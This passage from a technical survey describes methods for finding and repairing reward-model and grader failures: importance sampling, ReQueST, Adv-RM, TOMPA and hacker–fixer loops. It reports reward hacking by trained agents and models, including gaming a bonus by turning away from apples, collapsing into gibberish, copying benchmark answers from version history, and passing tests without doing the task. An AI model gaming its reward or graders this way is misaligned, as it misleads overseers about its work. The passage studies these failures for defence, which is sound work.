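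The approach assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that the approach is insufficient if the finished agent's failures look nothing like its earlier ones, but the assumption held well enough in both of their tasks. It is less safe for reward models, at least if "weaker" means "smaller". When Zhao and colleagues tested judges on nearly empty answers, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted far fewer of them than the 72-billion-parameter one.

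### Importance sampling

Finding one failure does not reveal how common failures are, and the raw failure count from a search among hard cases would greatly overstate the rate. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws starting conditions from a distribution q that favours hard cases, instead of the natural distribution p, and gives each failure a weight that undoes the favouritism:

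estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · Cᵢ

where Cᵢ is 1 if trial i ended in failure and 0 otherwise. On average this gives the right answer for any q that can produce every failing condition. The choice of q affects only how much the estimate varies from run to run. Uesato and colleagues proved that the variation is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x) · √f(x). In practice, the tester draws a condition from p, keeps it with probability √f(x), and runs the agent only on the conditions kept.

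Suppose 99 per cent of starting conditions are easy, with a failure chance of one in a million, and 1 per cent are hard, with a failure chance of one in a hundred. The true failure rate is about 1.01 in 10,000, so 10,000 ordinary trials would produce about one failure. The square-root rule samples hard and easy conditions about equally often. Of 10,000 trials, about 5,000 start from hard conditions and yield about 50 failures, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The weights sum to 1.0, and dividing by 10,000 gives an estimate of 1.0 in 10,000.

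In the same example, however, an easy condition also fails in about one run out of 200. Its weight is 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so that one failure roughly triples the estimate. If the predictor assigns almost no probability to some kind of failure, most runs contain no example of it, and their estimates are too low even though they look steady.

Uesato and colleagues counted how many episodes each method needed to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three 95 per cent of the time. Importance sampling needed 750 episodes for driving and 15,000 for the humanoid, while ordinary sampling needed 11,000 and 510,000. As a safeguard, they suggested running ordinary sampling alongside importance sampling, which at worst doubles the number of episodes needed.

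They also used the estimates to choose among 50 saved versions of a humanoid agent. Even after 500,000 episodes of ordinary sampling, 36 of the 50 had shown no failures and were tied. Importance sampling selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one ordinary sampling would pick. Taking the last version would have been a poor choice, because reliability rose and fell during training.

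### ReQueST and the reward model

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) extends the search to the reward model. Its algorithm, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), generates behaviour that no agent has yet performed. The user labels this behaviour, and the algorithm trains the reward model on the labels.

The algorithm first needs a model of the environment. An agent moves at random, and a generative model learns from the recordings what starting states look like and what each action leads to. The algorithm then uses this model to compose trajectories. The user labels every step as good, unsafe or neutral, and an ensemble of four networks learns to predict the labels. The predicted reward is the average of three fixed values, one for each label, weighted by the labels' predicted probabilities. In one task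 the values were 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral. Composing and labelling alternate until the user is satisfied with the reward model, and an agent acts on it only after that.

Each query is the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the generative model, and λ sets how much realism counts. Reddy and colleagues used four versions of J, each of which produces its own queries:

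- uncertainty, measured as the disagreement among the four networks;
- predicted reward, to bring up behaviour that scores well and may be a hack;
- predicted badness, which is the predicted reward with its sign reversed, to bring up unsafe behaviour that ordinary data seldom contain;
- novelty, measured as the distance from trajectories the user has already labelled.

The reward model and the generative model are both neural networks, so the algorithm can compute how a small change in any state or action would alter the total, and use this to improve the trajectory step by step.

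Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of λ. Suppose J is predicted reward and a driving task has three candidate queries.

| Candidate | J | log p | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The road flickers and the car is in two places | 8 | −60 | **8** | 2 | −52 |
| The car cuts a corner across the grass | 5 | −20 | 5 | **3** | −15 |
| The car drives down the road | 1 | −5 | 1 | 0.5 | **−4** |

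At λ = 0, the user sees a picture that makes no sense, and at λ = 1, the user sees one that doesn't help train the reward model. The middle setting shows the shortcut across the grass, which the reward model overrates and the user can recognise as bad.

The queries with high predicted reward are the most similar to the 2018 proposal's search for reward hacks. But none of the four versions looks for a minimal failure. The realism term favours probable trajectories, which need not be close to acceptable ones.

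### Results with simulated users

All the users in these experiments were programs. In two tasks the program read the true reward, and in the third it was a classifier trained on the full set of labelled data. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with a method adapted from Christiano and colleagues, in which a policy acts in the training environment and the user labels what it does.

In the digit task, the learner had to classify handwritten digits. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4, so the comparison method never obtained a label for any of the test digits. ReQueST could generate images of those digits and did much better. It had some advantage because its generative model had trained on images of all ten digits.

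In the navigation task, a point moves across a square towards a goal and must avoid a trap in the upper right corner. It starts in the lower left, far from the trap, during training and in the upper right at test time. Policies acting in the training environment never came near the trap, so their reward models contained no information about it. Agents trained on those reward models never reached the goal in the test environment and had a failure rate of 75 per cent. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

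In this task, the search also caught a reward hack before any agent had acted on it. The first demonstrations had shown neutral states in the lower left and good ones further up and to the right. The reward model extrapolated and gave its highest scores to the far corner, well past the goal. The first high-reward queries were there, and after the simulated user labelled them neutral, later queries were concentrated inside the goal.

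The third task was a car-racing video game, which the reward model receives as small colour images. ReQueST again earned more true reward than the comparison methods, mainly because policies in the training environment seldom left the road and so produced few examples of unsafe driving.

These gains depended partly on the task setup. When Reddy and colleagues tested the digit and navigation reward models in the training environment, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods and sometimes did worse. Labels on real behaviour are more useful when the agent will meet the same situations again. Each result also comes from only three random seeds.

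They then removed the four kinds of query one at a time. Removing the uncertainty queries hurt performance in digits and navigation, while removing the low-reward queries hurt most in car racing. In navigation, removing only the high-reward queries did no harm, even though they had exposed the hack. This may be because the novelty queries also went to the corners of the square.

### The test with people

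In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. The agent's task was to collect three apples in a three-dimensional arena, seen from a first-person view. In one version, the agent could fall off the arena's open edges. In another, the distance between two red blocks determined the reward, so an agent that pushed the blocks apart was tampering with its own reward.

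| Work | Contractors | Material | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the arena safely | 20 | 15,000 trajectories | 160 |
| Labelling random synthetic clips | 1 | 500 clips | 8 |
| Labelling optimised synthetic clips | 1 | 200 clips | 2 |

The contractor labelled a clip by drawing a curve of how well the agent was doing at each moment. Half of the optimised clips maximised the predicted reward and half minimised it. Rahtz and colleagues did not use the uncertainty and novelty queries.

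In the arena with open edges, the ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. A conventional agent trained on the true reward ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts, all of them mistakes by the contractors who explored the arena. In the arena with the blocks, only ReQueST learned the task. The conventional agent learned to move the blocks instead.

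So the method works with real people, and the labelling took little of their time. None of the four comparison agents left out the optimised clips, so we can't tell how much those last 200 clips added to the first 500. Performance levelled off at about 250 clips, which suggests that the labels were not the main limit. Rahtz and colleagues attribute most of the reward model's mistakes to the synthetic video, in which apples shimmered in and out of view and long sequences sometimes became a jumble of colours.

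The agent also found a reward hack that this search could hardly have caught. A reward for being near an apple gives the agent no reason to eat it, so the researchers added a hand-written bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward rose above 0.7 and soon afterwards dropped below 0.1, as it does when an apple disappears. The agent learned to trigger the bonus by approaching an apple, turning sharply away, looking back and repeating. This resembles the spider trick in Hero, but here the fault lay in the bonus. The search optimised only the reward model's predictions and left the bonus out. An adversary has to attack the whole reward that the policy will receive, including any hand-written parts.

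### What carried over to language models

These experiments are some years old and took place in small simulated worlds. Language models remove the largest item in the table above, the 160 hours spent recording examples for the generative model, because a language model is already a generative model of realistic text. The gradient search does not transfer as directly, since text consists of separate words, and later researchers trained language models to write the attacks.

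Random testing misleads with language models too. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

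Angell and colleagues estimated such probabilities using importance sampling over a model's answers. They made an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sampled answers from that version, and weighted each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. As with the early humanoids, a weaker version of the system guides the search.

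Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, studied even rarer events by training the second model's parameters directly. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included in the comparison. They used models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters and mostly tested events simple enough to verify, such as whether a certain token appears. As in the worked example, training can concentrate the second model on a few easily discovered failures, so that the others almost never turn up and have very large weights when they do. Yang and colleagues therefore monitored these weights during training and pulled the model back towards the original when they became unstable.

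Other methods don't use a second model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sampled only from the original model and took more samples from partial answers that seemed likely, based on the model's internal representations, to end in the rare event. This applies a failure predictor to partial answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimated the risk at deployment scale by extrapolating from the model's behaviour on a limited set of test queries. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest targets, a search over inputs often finds no triggering input, and the estimate falls to zero.

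Angell and Yang and their colleagues, like Uesato and colleagues, studied the outputs of policies. A tester could use the same mathematics with the rare event defined as an answer that the reward model scores highly and the reference judge rejects. But every high-scoring sample would then need a verdict, so the saving is largest when a program or another model can give it.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) applies the question behind ReQueST's four kinds of query, which examples are worth labelling, to language reward models. It collected answers from 30 models and compared rules for choosing which two answers to each prompt to label, with a large language model supplying the labels. The starting model scored 0.290 on a reward-model benchmark. Training on random pairs raised the score by 0.278 and training on the most uncertain pairs by 0.297, a difference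 within the noise. Training on pairs in which one answer could plausibly be much better than the other raised it by 0.339.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues the opposite, that near-ties are the most informative pairs because they are the most ambiguous. The two positions are easier to reconcile if we distinguish pairs on which every model is unsure from pairs on which the models disagree. Suppose an ensemble of four reward models gives an average probability of 0.5 that answer A is better than answer B. If all four give 0.5, the answers are probably about equally good, and a label would be close to random. If two give 0.95 and two give 0.05, a label shows which two models are wrong. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses this distinction. It computes the entropy of each model's prediction, which is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.20 at 0.95, and discards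 the pair if the average exceeds 0.6. Of the remaining prompts, those on which the models disagree go to the labeller, and the ensemble labels the others for policy training.

Disagreement can't reveal a flaw that all the reward models share, which is a serious limitation for catching reward hacking. The models agree with one another, so the pair never reaches a person, and under AERO's rule the policy would then train on the ensemble's wrong label. The spider trick might well have been a shared error, since models trained on the same ordinary play could all learn to give the reward early. Searching for high predicted reward can find such errors, which is a good reason to keep those queries even though they did not matter in the navigation test.

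### Realistic or informative queries

The best value of λ differed between the three ReQueST tasks. An intermediate value worked best for digits. In navigation, only λ = 0 solved the task, but Reddy and colleagues had designed the task to have that result and tried only the two extremes. The strictest setting, which required every trajectory to obey the learned dynamics, worked best for car racing, where the training and test situations were alike and unrealistic frames are hard to label. Even high finite values of λ had produced incomprehensible video, so the researchers also began each query from a real frame.

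If the value is too low, people cannot tell what they are looking at, but this shows up in the labelling only if the interface lets them say so. Rahtz and colleagues told their contractors to draw a zero when the video was too blurry to follow, but zero was also the correct label for a clear view with no apple in it, so unreadable frames entered the data as ordinary neutral ones. A separate "cannot judge" answer, like the option to decline that Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors, would keep those frames out and give a warning when they become more common. The simulated users in ReQueST always returned a label, so those experiments probably understate the problems that strange queries cause.

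A value that is too high is harder to notice. The user agrees with nearly every prediction, retraining changes little, and the reward model seems to need no more training. In the navigation task, the strictest setting would have given this impression while the trap was still unlabelled. Lowering λ for a small share of the queries helps check for this problem. If the user still agrees with the predictions when the behaviour is stranger but readable, that agreement is stronger evidence that the reward model is right.

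For language models that train under a KL penalty, the mathematics suggests a starting value for the high-reward queries. With a penalty of strength β, the policy that earns the most on average gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The most probable response under that fully optimised policy is the one that maximises r(x, y) + β · log π_ref(y|x). This is ReQueST's objective with predicted reward as J, the reference model as the measure of realism, and λ = β, so a search with these settings looks for that response. A higher λ would miss hacks whose extra reward outweighs the policy's penalty for departing from the reference model, and a much lower one would waste the reviewer's time on text that the policy would hardly ever write.

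## Training a language model to attack a reward model

A search for high-scoring responses finds good answers as well as failures. People can't separate the two during the search, because training a language model by reinforcement learning requires judging thousands of responses. Bukharin and colleagues used another reward model instead. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write responses that the reward model under attack (the target) scores highly and a comparison model scores very low. It includes searching, retraining and searching again, but not the human review that the 2018 proposal called for. Other researchers have found such responses by steering a model's decoding, or by training a hacker model against an auditor.

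### The adversary's reward

Let t be the target's score for a response and c the comparison model's score, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold τ is the average target score of the responses that the adversary's starting model writes for the same prompt. The adversary earns

t − λc, if t > τ

t − 25, otherwise

Here λ is the weight on the comparison model (not the realism weight in ReQueST). Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12. They intended the constant to make any response below the threshold earn less than one above it. However, their settings list the constant as −25, which would make it a bonus in the printed formula.

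Suppose the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?", τ is 0.2, and the adversary writes two responses. The scores are invented.

| Response | t | c | Reward if λ = 1 | Reward if λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice in a very tidy list | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | −6.0 |
| Sound advice interrupted by a run of random words | 0.6 | −2.0 | 2.6 | 20.6 |

Both models score the tidy list above average and differ only on how far above, so it is not much of a failure. With equal weights, the list would still earn more than the garbled answer. At λ = 10, the garbled answer earns much more, because the adversary gains far more by lowering c than by raising t. But the adversary still can't ignore the target score. If the garbled answer's target score fell from 0.6 to 0.1, below the threshold, its reward would drop from 20.6 to −24.9.

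After training, a filter keeps only responses that score above τ and whose t − λc is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting model's responses. If t and c have a correlation of 0.8 on the starting model's responses, the standard deviation of t − 10c is √(1 + 100 − 16), or about 9.2. The garbled answer is then 2.2 standard deviations above average and passes. With t at 0.6, any c below about −1.75 would be enough, so in practice the filter keeps responses that the comparison model places among its worst few per cent.

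This assumes that strong disagreement is a sign of poor quality. Bukharin and colleagues checked the assumption using a "gold" reward model as the reference judge. The correlation between t − λc and the gold score was −0.05 for ordinary responses, so disagreement was almost unrelated to quality. It was −0.70 for the adversary's responses, where disagreement was much larger. Disagreement between reward models is therefore a good signal for finding failures, but penalizing it during ordinary policy training would mostly add noise.

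### Attacks on three leading reward models

The first experiments used a simulated setting. The target and the comparison model each had 8 billion parameters and differed only in the random order of their training data. An attack counted as a strict success if the target scored the response above average and the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM met this standard on 93 per cent of training prompts and, taking the best of four attempts, on every held-out prompt.

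Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three reward models that were near the top of a public benchmark at the time. Four annotators compared 50 pairs of responses per method without knowing which method had produced them. A pair counted as a success if the annotators ranked its responses in the opposite order to the target reward model.

| Target | Weakness the adversary found | Adv-RM | Word substitution | Over-optimisation |
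|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Responses that repeat the prompt | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 13% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Responses without punctuation | 79% | 18% | 18% |

With 50 pairs per method, Adv-RM's two lower figures, 83 and 79 per cent, each have a standard error of more than five points, so the difference between them means little. These figures come from human judgments, and one language-model judge gave only 24 per cent where the humans gave 83. The attacks hardly transferred from one reward model to another, which suggests that each model needs its own search.

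The adversary started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has about one fortieth as many parameters as the largest target. Amodei and colleagues wanted a checking agent to be more powerful than the system it checks. Here, that extra power comes from thousands of attempts and the comparison model's judgement.

The over-optimisation method trained an ordinary policy against the target for three times the duration that gave the best results, then used its responses as attacks. Most of these were still decent answers with quirks such as excessive formatting, so searching for a high score alone does not find bad responses quickly. The word-substitution method, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms. This usually leaves the quality of an answer about the same, so the target's ranking seldom conflicts with the annotators' ranking.

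The poor result for word substitution also reflects a small budget of 50 to 100 attempts per response. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) allowed up to 512 rounds of edits to a rejected response, with 256 candidates in each round. When a language model proposed the replacement words, the edited response outscored the better one in 99 per cent of cases, after 49 edits on average. Their target model was much smaller, at 3 billion parameters, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, a developer who finds no failures after a few dozen substitutions has very little evidence that the reward model is robust.

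In the simulated setting, removing Adv-RM's filter lowered the strict success rate from 93 to 73 per cent. Removing the unequal weights lowered it to 16 per cent, because the adversary then found responses like the tidy list. Removing the threshold lowered it to zero, because an adversary with no threshold to clear can earn a high reward by writing text that every reward model scores badly.

Adv-RM does not reward the adversary for staying close to an acceptable answer, so the failures it finds are not minimal. A developer who wants a short case for review would have to cut the responses down afterwards, for example by delta debugging.

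### Repairing the reward model

Bukharin and colleagues trained their own 8-billion-parameter reward models instead of retraining the three leading models. They attacked their own models and made preference pairs from the results. In each pair, the rejected response comes from the adversary, and the preferred response comes from the starting model and has an above-average target score.

A rule therefore assigns every label without human review. This saves reviewers' time and works as long as nearly all the attacks are real failures. For two of the three targets in the human test, about one pair in five did not meet the criterion. Some of those pairs may have been ties, but a rule that labels every pair the same way would still add doubtful or wrong labels to the feedback dataset.

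Each round added about 1,000 pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. The adversary then attacked the new model. After two rounds the attacks no longer succeeded, and the researchers stopped.

The repair mainly made training more stable. Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against the ordinary one. In the simulated setting, the best gold score a policy reached rose only slightly, so the repair mostly delayed or prevented the later decline. The repaired model scored 84.0 on the public benchmark RewardBench and the ordinary one scored 83.3, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have seen almost no reason to make the repair.

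RRM, a simpler method, was a strong competitor to Adv-RM. It adds unrelated responses from other prompts to the training data, so it needs no adversary. Policies trained more stably with Adv-RM in the tests with real preference data, but the two methods can be combined, and RRM is an obvious thing to try before running an adversarial search.

About 1,000 adversarial pairs gave the best policy, and adding more made it worse. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the reward model overfits to the adversary's responses because they are too similar to one another. For example, after the first hundred responses without punctuation, another nine hundred would add little new information.

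The extra cost was in computation. The reported times, in hours on A100 graphics processors, add up as follows.

| Work | Ordinary training | Adv-RM, two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward models | 32 | 96 |
| Training adversaries | 0 | 384 |
| Training the final policy | 192 | 192 |
| Total | 224 | 672 |

Each adversary takes as long to train as the policy, 12 hours on 16 processors, and this training accounts for most of the increase. The total seems to leave out the comparison model, which takes another 32 hours to train if the developer doesn't already have one. Adv-RM required no additional human labels, so these figures don't include human labeling, the expense that worried Leike and colleagues most.

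### Failures that both models share

Adv-RM can't find a failure that the comparison model also overrates, and the adversary learns to avoid such failures. Suppose a false but flattering answer scores 2.0 with both models. At λ = 10, the adversary's reward is 2.0 − 10 × 2.0 = −18, so training makes that answer less likely.

The high success rates don't address this problem, because they measure what share of the responses found were real failures, not how many failures the search missed. An adversary that finds one weakness and exploits it for every prompt can have a success rate of 100 per cent.

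Reward models trained on the same labels can share errors, as the members of an ensemble can, and using different random seeds does not remove those errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic graders, cites a finding that nine leading language-model judges together amounted to only about two independent votes. Adding a third or fourth comparison model may therefore help less than it seems.

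A comparison model with a different developer and different training data from the target is a better choice, because it is less likely to share the target's errors. Adv-RM reached 100 per cent success only against the Skywork model, where the comparison model came from Nvidia. The other two targets and their comparison models were all Nvidia models. Shared errors would produce this pattern, but so could differences in the targets' own robustness, and three cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

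Disagreement between two checkers written as programs is more dependable than disagreement between two reward models. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) compares a loose checker with a strict one and flags any answer that the loose checker accepts and the strict one rejects. A developer can build the strict checker to err towards rejection. There is no guarantee that a second reward model will err that way, and it may be too generous to the same answers as the target.

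The practical remedy, as with ReQueST's high-reward queries, is to reserve some human reviews for responses that both models score highly. Most of these reviews will confirm that a good answer is good, so they are an inefficient way to find failures, but they are the only part of the search that can reveal a flattering falsehood of this kind.

### TOMPA and high-scoring gibberish

An attack that uses only the target's score doesn't have this blind spot. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Manipulation*, built one called TOMPA (token mapping perturbation attack), which needs no comparison model or access to the target's parameters. It doesn't have to tell good responses from bad, because practically everything in the space it searches is nonsense.

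Each token has a number in a language model's vocabulary. Normally, software turns the policy's tokens into text and then converts the text into the reward model's tokens. TOMPA skips this conversion and passes the numbers straight to the reward model. If the two models use different vocabularies, the same number stands for different pieces of text, so a fluent answer from the policy reaches the reward model as a jumble. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy until the reward model gives the jumble a high score.

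Zhang and colleagues trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and tested on 100 others, with eight responses to each. They compared the scores of these responses with the scores of GPT-5's answers and of random tokens.

| Target | Adversary | GPT-5's answers | Random tokens | TOMPA | TOMPA responses above GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.1 | −7.9 | 16.9 | 98% |
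| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 17.5 | −3.4 | 33.6 | 98% |

The Llama-based target ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The winning responses contained repeated fragments of several languages, pieces of computer code and tokens reserved for special purposes. No reader would prefer these responses to GPT-5's answers, so nobody needs to label them. Random tokens scored low, which shows that these reward models don't simply overrate anything unfamiliar and that the search had to find particular patterns.

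The scores also depended on length. When the researchers cut the responses short, both targets gave low or negative scores to anything below about 1,000 tokens. The Llama-based target's score was still only about 7 at 1,792 tokens, but above 30 at the full 2,048. A method that works by removing parts would probably not shorten these failures much.

A developer should convert such a sequence to text, retokenize the text for the reward model and score it again before assuming a policy could write it. Retokenizing may not reproduce the same tokens, particularly the reserved ones. The Qwen vocabulary is larger than the Llama one, and Zhang and colleagues replaced any token number beyond the end of the Llama vocabulary with the last valid number. That may be why reserved tokens dominated the responses to the Llama-based target.

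### Whether nonsense inputs matter

The case for ignoring gibberish is that a policy under a KL penalty may never write it, because the charge adds up over the whole response. Take β = 0.01 and suppose the policy has learned to write a 2,048-token sequence with near certainty. If the reference model gives each token a probability of one in 10,000, the charge is

0.01 × 2,048 × ln 10,000 ≈ 189 points

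TOMPA's responses beat GPT-5's answers by only about 16 points on the Llama-based target, so the policy would lose much more reward than it gained this way.

But the KL penalty is much smaller for repetitive gibberish, because once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model assigns high probability to further repetitions. Suppose the first 50 tokens are as improbable as before and the reference model gives each remaining token a probability of 0.9. The penalty falls to about 6.7 points, which is less than the policy gains in reward. For a one-word reply with a probability of one in a million, the penalty is only 0.14 points. The KL penalty therefore protects well against long, varied nonsense but very little against a reply such as "Solution".

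A policy also has to find the pattern before it can exploit it. TOMPA's adversaries started with nonsense that scored about −15 and −17, and their scores improved from there. An ordinary policy starts with readable answers. If each step towards gibberish lowers the score, training pushes the policy back long before it reaches a high-scoring pattern.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found something similar when they altered an otherwise perfect arithmetic grader to accept any response that contained a chosen phrase. If the phrase was common at the start of training and tended to accompany wrong answers, the policy learned to use it and its accuracy collapsed. If the phrase was rare, as gibberish is, and accompanied wrong answers, it usually became rarer still and did no harm.

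However, ordinary training has produced gibberish without any adversary. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on mathematics problems. A program checked each answer, and a fine-tuned language model rechecked the answers it rejected. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply while the true success rate fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long meaningless text. Zhao and colleagues had seen a similar collapse into near-empty answers.

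Huang and colleagues also trained a policy against the same checking model before it was fine-tuned, and the policy did not exploit it. In a later test, though, gibberish fooled that version 20.8 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned version 10.6 per cent. They suggest that the policy was too weak to exploit the flaw, but the same kind of policy did find gibberish that fooled the fine-tuned version. Chance may explain the difference just as well. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which five of ten runs with the same judge collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

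The type of reward may explain why these results differ from the argument about ordinary policies. A yes-or-no grader gives zero to a wrong answer and zero to most nonsense. On a problem that the policy can't solve, it loses nothing by trying a stray symbol, and training reinforces even a single success. A reward model with a continuous score usually gives nonsense a lower score, so the policy has to accept less reward before it can gain more. Gibberish failures therefore deserve more attention with yes-or-no graders and on tasks where the policy often fails.

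They also matter when a reward model scores text from outside sources. Developers use reward models to select training data and screen responses, and a KL penalty on the policy has no effect on text that outsiders submit.

A reward model that resists gibberish may still be easy to exploit. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole. It first used gradients to search for token sequences that raise the score of flawed reasoning. Adding 100 tokens found this way raised one 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model resisted completely, and its score fell from 0.66 to 0.44. But policies trained against these reward models on competition problems reached scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4 per cent. Against the Qwen model, the policy learned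 to write very little, which left few steps to fault. The token search had not found this strategy, which is fluent, natural and easy for a policy to reach.

On balance, readable failures deserve more of a reviewer's time than gibberish does. Software can remove most gibberish by checking the probability that an ordinary language model assigns to the text, and the rest is easy to label. A plausible answer with a serious flaw passes that check, so a person has to judge it.

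### Choices in setting up a search

The natural **starting model** for the adversary is the one the developer plans to train as the policy, because the failures it finds will then resemble those the policy could reach. Adv-RM starts both the adversary and the final policy from the same 8-billion-parameter model. A stronger adversary may find subtler errors and gives some warning of what a later policy could exploit. A weaker one can make the reward model look more robust than it is, if Huang and colleagues are right about why their untrained checker survived.

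The attacker's training needs a separate setting for how close its responses stay to natural text. Adv-RM's reward formula doesn't penalize departures from the starting model, and some of the responses it finds include gibberish. A developer can add the KL penalty that will be used in training the policy, but should allow for the difference in scale. The garbled answer in the worked example earned 20.6 points, so a penalty strong enough to restrain a policy that gains one or two points would hardly affect it. If the budget allows two runs, the developer can use a realistic penalty in one to see what the policy might do, and omit it in the other to see which responses the reward model would score highly without that constraint.

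Diversity is harder to obtain, because reinforcement learning rewards an adversary for repeating whatever works. Adv-RM collects responses throughout the adversary's training, which preserves some early variety. Running several adversaries with different comparison models should help, as should limiting how many near-identical examples enter the feedback dataset.

Tamber and colleagues showed why it matters to train a reward model against varied attacks. Training against inserted sentences cut the success rate of that attack from 2.3 to 0.03 per cent, but word replacements proposed by a language model still succeeded 98 per cent of the time. Training against four kinds of attack together gave broader protection. The average number of word replacements needed for a success rose from 49 to 83, but 97 per cent of these attacks still eventually succeeded.

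They also noted that Bukharin and colleagues had not tested their repaired models against standard attacks. This affects when to stop. An adversary may no longer find failures because the reward model is sound, because the adversary has settled on a poor strategy, or because the comparison model shares the remaining errors. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that researchers had retrained on known adversarial tokens. Retraining prevented all eight earlier collapses from recurring, but a new search still found tokens that fooled the retrained judges 9 to 31 per cent of the time.

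A sensible stopping test is therefore to search again with a new random seed, a comparison model from another developer, or a different method of attack. In Adv-RM's setting, training another adversary takes 192 GPU hours, as much as training the final policy once. If this new search finds only variations on weaknesses already in the feedback dataset, another round of the same search is unlikely to be worth the money.

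## Agents that attack tests and other graders

Adv-RM needed a second reward model to tell good responses from bad ones, and the two models could share errors. The search is more reliable when a program supplies the reward. This program, called a grader, may run tests on the policy's code, compare an answer with a stored solution, or inspect the files an agent leaves behind.

### Why programs supply much of the reward

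Much of the training that teaches language models to reason, write code and use tools now relies on graders. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) call this approach a more reliable alternative to preference-based methods. A program can check thousands of attempts without a person, and a confident tone does not affect the result. Their grader, built for agents that use phone apps, compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a list of required actions. It uses a language model only where the wording can vary. On 450 hand-labelled attempts, it agreed with people 98 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a language model judging alone.

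A grader can show high agreement on a sample of attempts and still fail against an agent that benefits from the grader's mistakes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describe a coding model that scored 81.4 per cent on a well-known benchmark but had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' version history. Reinforcement learning seems to encourage such behaviour. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two sibling models on the same tasks and found substantially more hacking in the one trained by reinforcement learning.

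### What changes in the procedure

The steps from the 2018 proposal still apply, but most of the parts are different.

| Part | Learned reward model | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A model trained to write misleading responses | A coding agent told to pass without doing the task |
| Failure | A bad response that scores highly | A wrong solution that passes |
| Reference judge | People or another reward model | A correct solution to compare with, a model, or a person |
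| Repair | New labelled examples and retraining | A patch to the grader or its surroundings |
| Main risk of the repair | The model learns the examples but keeps the weakness | The grader starts rejecting correct work |

A clear-cut check makes several of these steps easier. Developers can find the line of the grader's code that let an exploit through, replay the exploit exactly to see whether a patch stops it, and run a known correct solution to see whether it still passes. With a learned reward model, training on a new label changes the scores of other responses in ways that nobody can read from the parameters, so it takes more work to show that a repair worked.

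### The hacker–fixer loop

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) first measured how many graders need repair. They took 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work at the command line, and told three frontier models to pass them without doing the work. The models found exploits for 323 tasks, or 16 per cent, even though they could not read the graders.

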